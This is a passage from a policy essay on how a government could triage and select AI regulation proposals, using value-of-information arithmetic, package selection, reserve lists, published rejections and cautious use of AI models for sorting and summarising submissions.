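Without further study, the official should choose the hospitals. There is a 30% chance that a perfect study would show the better outcome for licensing, in which case the official would switch to licensing and gain £60 million. Otherwise, the official would still choose the hospitals.

Value of a perfect study = 0.3 × (£120 million − £60 million) = £18 million

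Real studies are sometimes wrong, so suppose a pilot scheme gives the right answer 80% of the time. There is a 24% chance (0.3 × 0.8) that it correctly leads the official to switch, gaining £60 million, and a 14% chance (0.7 × 0.2) that it leads the official to switch by mistake, losing £40 million.

Value of the pilot = 0.24 × £60 million − 0.14 × £40 million = £8.8 million

The pilot is worth running if it costs less than that, including any harm that occurs during the delay. If a year's delay would allow £10 million of harm, the official should skip the pilot and fund the hospitals now. If the hospital measure prevented £130 million of harm, even a perfect study of licensing would be worth nothing, because licensing would prevent less than that even in the best case.

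By the same test, Charity Entrepreneurship could leave the PASTEUR Act dispute unsettled, because the campaign looked cheap on either side's figures.

### Why the best package is not the top of the list

Suppose four measures remain after the stress tests, and the government has a budget of 10. The power to halt a deployment is worth only 1 by itself, because officials would rarely know when to use it. If they also have independent test results to guide them, it is worth 5 more.

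| Measure | Cost | Value alone | Value per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Chip tracking | 6 | 5 | 0.83 |
| Independent testing | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Power to halt deployment | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |

An official who works down the list by value per unit of cost will choose incident reporting and then chip tracking. They cost 9 and are worth 8, and nothing else fits in the budget. The best package is incident reporting, testing and the power to halt, which costs exactly 10:

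3 + 3 + 1 + 5 = 12

This package includes the lowest-ranked measure and leaves out the second-ranked one. The extra value of 5 is the least certain number in the calculation, but it doesn't have to be accurate, because this package beats the other as long as testing and the halting power together are worth more than 1 above the sum of their separate values.

With six measures left, there are only 64 possible packages and 15 pairs, so a team can check every pair for overlaps and mutual support in a day or two. The original 500 proposals form nearly 125,000 pairs, so joint selection has to come late. But by then the experts doing the quick scoring may already have discarded the halting power because it looks weak alone. To prevent this, the intake form should have a space for anything else the proposal needs to work, and the experts should score such combinations as a single proposal.

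The order of action matters too. Suppose the legislature has an even chance of granting the power to halt deployments. If the government pays for reporting and testing first, it gets a value of 12 if the legislature agrees and 6 if the legislature refuses, since the remaining 3 units of budget won't buy chip tracking. The average is 9. If the government asks for the power first, it can switch to reporting and chip tracking after a refusal, for a value of 8, so the average is 10. Starting with testing would still be better if alarming results raised the chance of agreement above two-thirds.

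### A reserve list for the next crisis

Officials should keep good measures that did not fit, such as chip tracking, on a reserve list, ready for the policy windows that Kingdon described. Each entry needs draft legal text, an up-to-date cost, an official responsible for it, and the event that would move it to the front. For chip tracking, that event might be the discovery of a large smuggling network or the start of talks on a treaty that inspectors would have to verify.

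Preparing an entry can be worthwhile even if it will probably go unused. Suppose an entry costs £50,000 to prepare, and there is a 5% chance each year that a suitable window opens. If having a draft ready would then raise the chance of adoption by 20 percentage points, and the measure would prevent £20 million of harm, the expected benefit is £200,000 in the first year.

0.05 × 0.20 × £20 million = £200,000 a year

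A reserve list can also make it easier to pass the wrong law quickly. After a disaster, ministers want to announce something, and a finished draft is tempting whether or not it addresses the cause. The responsible official should therefore have to explain how the measure would have prevented this disaster or would prevent a likely future one. Entries should lapse after a year unless somebody updates them, because a draft written for last year's AI models may have the wrong definitions.

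### Publishing the rejections

The government should publish every proposal with the stage it reached and the reason it went no further. The reason can often be a single line, such as "no agency has the power to do this" or "same effect as proposal 112 at twice the cost". Readers can then correct mistakes like those Halstead and Stewart found, and take up good ideas that did not suit that government. For example, another organisation might take up the rapid tests and protective equipment that Charity Entrepreneurship set aside.

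A triage process should publish its reasons along with its decision, because staff move on once the decision is made. Charity Entrepreneurship published its long list and scores, without some columns of notes, and promised posts about the other ideas "in the coming weeks". Nearly seven months later, a reader who had found none on the forum asked where they were. Canada did better by publishing its raw material at once, which spared critics a slow access-to-information request. Scassa wants this to become standard practice.

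Some proposals describe how to carry out an attack and would be reckless to publish. Rethink Priorities left several of its most promising ideas off its public list because they were confidential, sensitive or particularly risky. A government could publish the number of withheld proposals and let an outside reviewer with security clearance check the reasons for withholding them.

Each decision also needs a review date and a description of the evidence that would change it. For incident reporting, officials might ask after a year how many reports led to a warning that other companies acted on. If none did, they should fix the step that failed or spend the money elsewhere. For a rejected proposal, they should record what would make them reconsider it, such as its cost falling by half.

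### Letting AI do the sorting

AI already does some of this work. IFP, for example, used it to extract and group the American recommendations. Extraction is fairly safe to delegate to AI as long as somebody checks the entries, which they can do by comparing them with the originals.

According to Scassa, the Canadian ministry had unnamed language models sort the public's answers into themes, and staff made sure at least 90% went into the right category. With 64,600 answers, up to about 6,500 could still have been in the wrong place. The mistakes may not have been random, because an unusual objection is probably harder to classify than a familiar one.

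Using AI to summarise submissions is riskier than using it to sort them. Geist used two other language models to check what the Canadian summary had left out of the experts' reports, and Scassa found signs that it had also left things out of the public's answers. Respondents had asked for "strict regulation" and penalties, but the summary's conclusions mentioned only clearer and more streamlined rules. Scassa acknowledges that people can slant a summary without AI, but a description of the technical method can make the result look more objective than it is. A government could have models from two companies summarise the same submissions, then publish both summaries so that readers can see where they differ.

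Judging which proposals are best is harder still. To test AI models on this, Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher had confidently preferred one proposal by at least two points. They estimated that other researchers would agree with that preference 77% of the time. The best AI model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Nearly all the others did no better than chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

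With so few pairs, each model's score could easily be ten percentage points too high or too low, so the order of the models means little. The labels are also only the researchers' opinions, so a model with better judgement than theirs would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement objected that neither side had a fair chance, because people had about ten minutes per proposal and the models apparently could not search the web. These limitations are good reasons not to conclude that AI will stay bad at this, but they don't justify an official letting it choose a shortlist now.

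When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, models changed their estimated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, so an official who uses a model to compare proposals should run each comparison in both orders and discard the result if the winner changes. Models also gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to. In a government consultation, this could favour submissions that repeat the minister's own wording.

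AI seems better at designing a study than at choosing what to study. Hall and Myers (2026) tested this in political science in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* They found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. On this evidence, an official could reasonably ask AI to design a pilot scheme for licensing, but should not rely on it to decide whether licensing deserves one of the 30 places.

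Officials should also expect more AI-written submissions, and these will read well. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with papers by human researchers. In a blind expert review, the AI proposals came closest to the human papers on presentation and fell furthest behind on expected success. An expert with ten minutes to review a submission may well reward its presentation. Scoring only the short answers on the intake form would reduce that advantage, because they leave little room for style.

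### The case against ranking at all

Some critics will object that a ranking presents political choices as arithmetic. In the package above, somebody decided that the power to halt a deployment was worth 5 more when combined with testing. A person who expects AI to save many lives through better medicine, and fears that officials would use the power too often, might put that figure below zero. This disagreement is about values as well as facts, and a table with one number in each cell hides it.

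The objection is right about rankings published without their weights. But a minister who picks from an unranked list makes the same judgements without having to write them down. Elected politicians should set the weights, because they answer to voters, and experts should estimate the effects. If politicians cannot agree on the weights, officials can publish two rankings, one for each set, and any measure near the top of both is an easy choice.

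Ranking could also exclude people who already struggle to be heard. A company can pay economists to fill in the cost on a form, while a tenants' group worried about automated evictions may have nobody who knows how. Organisers of Canada's consultation neglected this problem. Scassa writes that the one-month response period favoured groups with time and money, and that the task force initially had no member from Canada's Black communities, although AI bias was one of the subjects under discussion. After Black academics protested, the government hurriedly added a law student. The civil society groups that boycotted the process set up their own People's Consultation on AI.

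A standard form would make this worse unless officials help people fill it in. They could accept "don't know" as an answer to the cost question and have their own analysts estimate the figure. They could also let people report a harm without proposing a remedy, since the tenants know what happened to them better than they know housing law. The rule of one top choice would help smaller groups, because a large company could no longer send 60 requests in one submission. It could still send its requests through several trade associations, so the form should require organisations to declare their funders.

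Lobbyists will try to influence the criteria. A company that gets "burden on industry" a larger weight can lower the ranking of every costly measure at once, which takes less effort than fighting each one separately. Officials can limit this by publishing the criteria before they invite submissions and changing them only between rounds. They can also draw the scoring experts at random from a large pool and hide the submitters' names from them. Organisations may also understate the cost of their own proposals. If officials compare claimed costs with actual costs at each review and publish the difference, a group that understates its costs will find it harder to be believed the next time.

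None of this would stop lobbying, which is just as common when there are no criteria. But without criteria, lobbyists make their case in private meetings about single measures, which outsiders find hard to follow. When the weights are published, opponents can at least join the argument over them.

The most practical worry is speed, since AI can change a lot in six months and a ranking may be out of date before the government acts on it. But the process above takes four people about ten weeks, roughly half the time the White House took to produce its plan after submissions closed. A team with only two weeks could skip the stress tests, spend a day on each of its ten best proposals, and treat the result as provisional. In an emergency, officials won't have time even for that and will have to use the reserve list.

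Officials also don't have to finish the analysis before acting. A government can adopt a cheap measure that is easy to withdraw, such as a voluntary reporting scheme, while it studies the expensive ones. As with the pilot scheme, officials should stop studying and choose once further delay would do more harm than the answer would do good.
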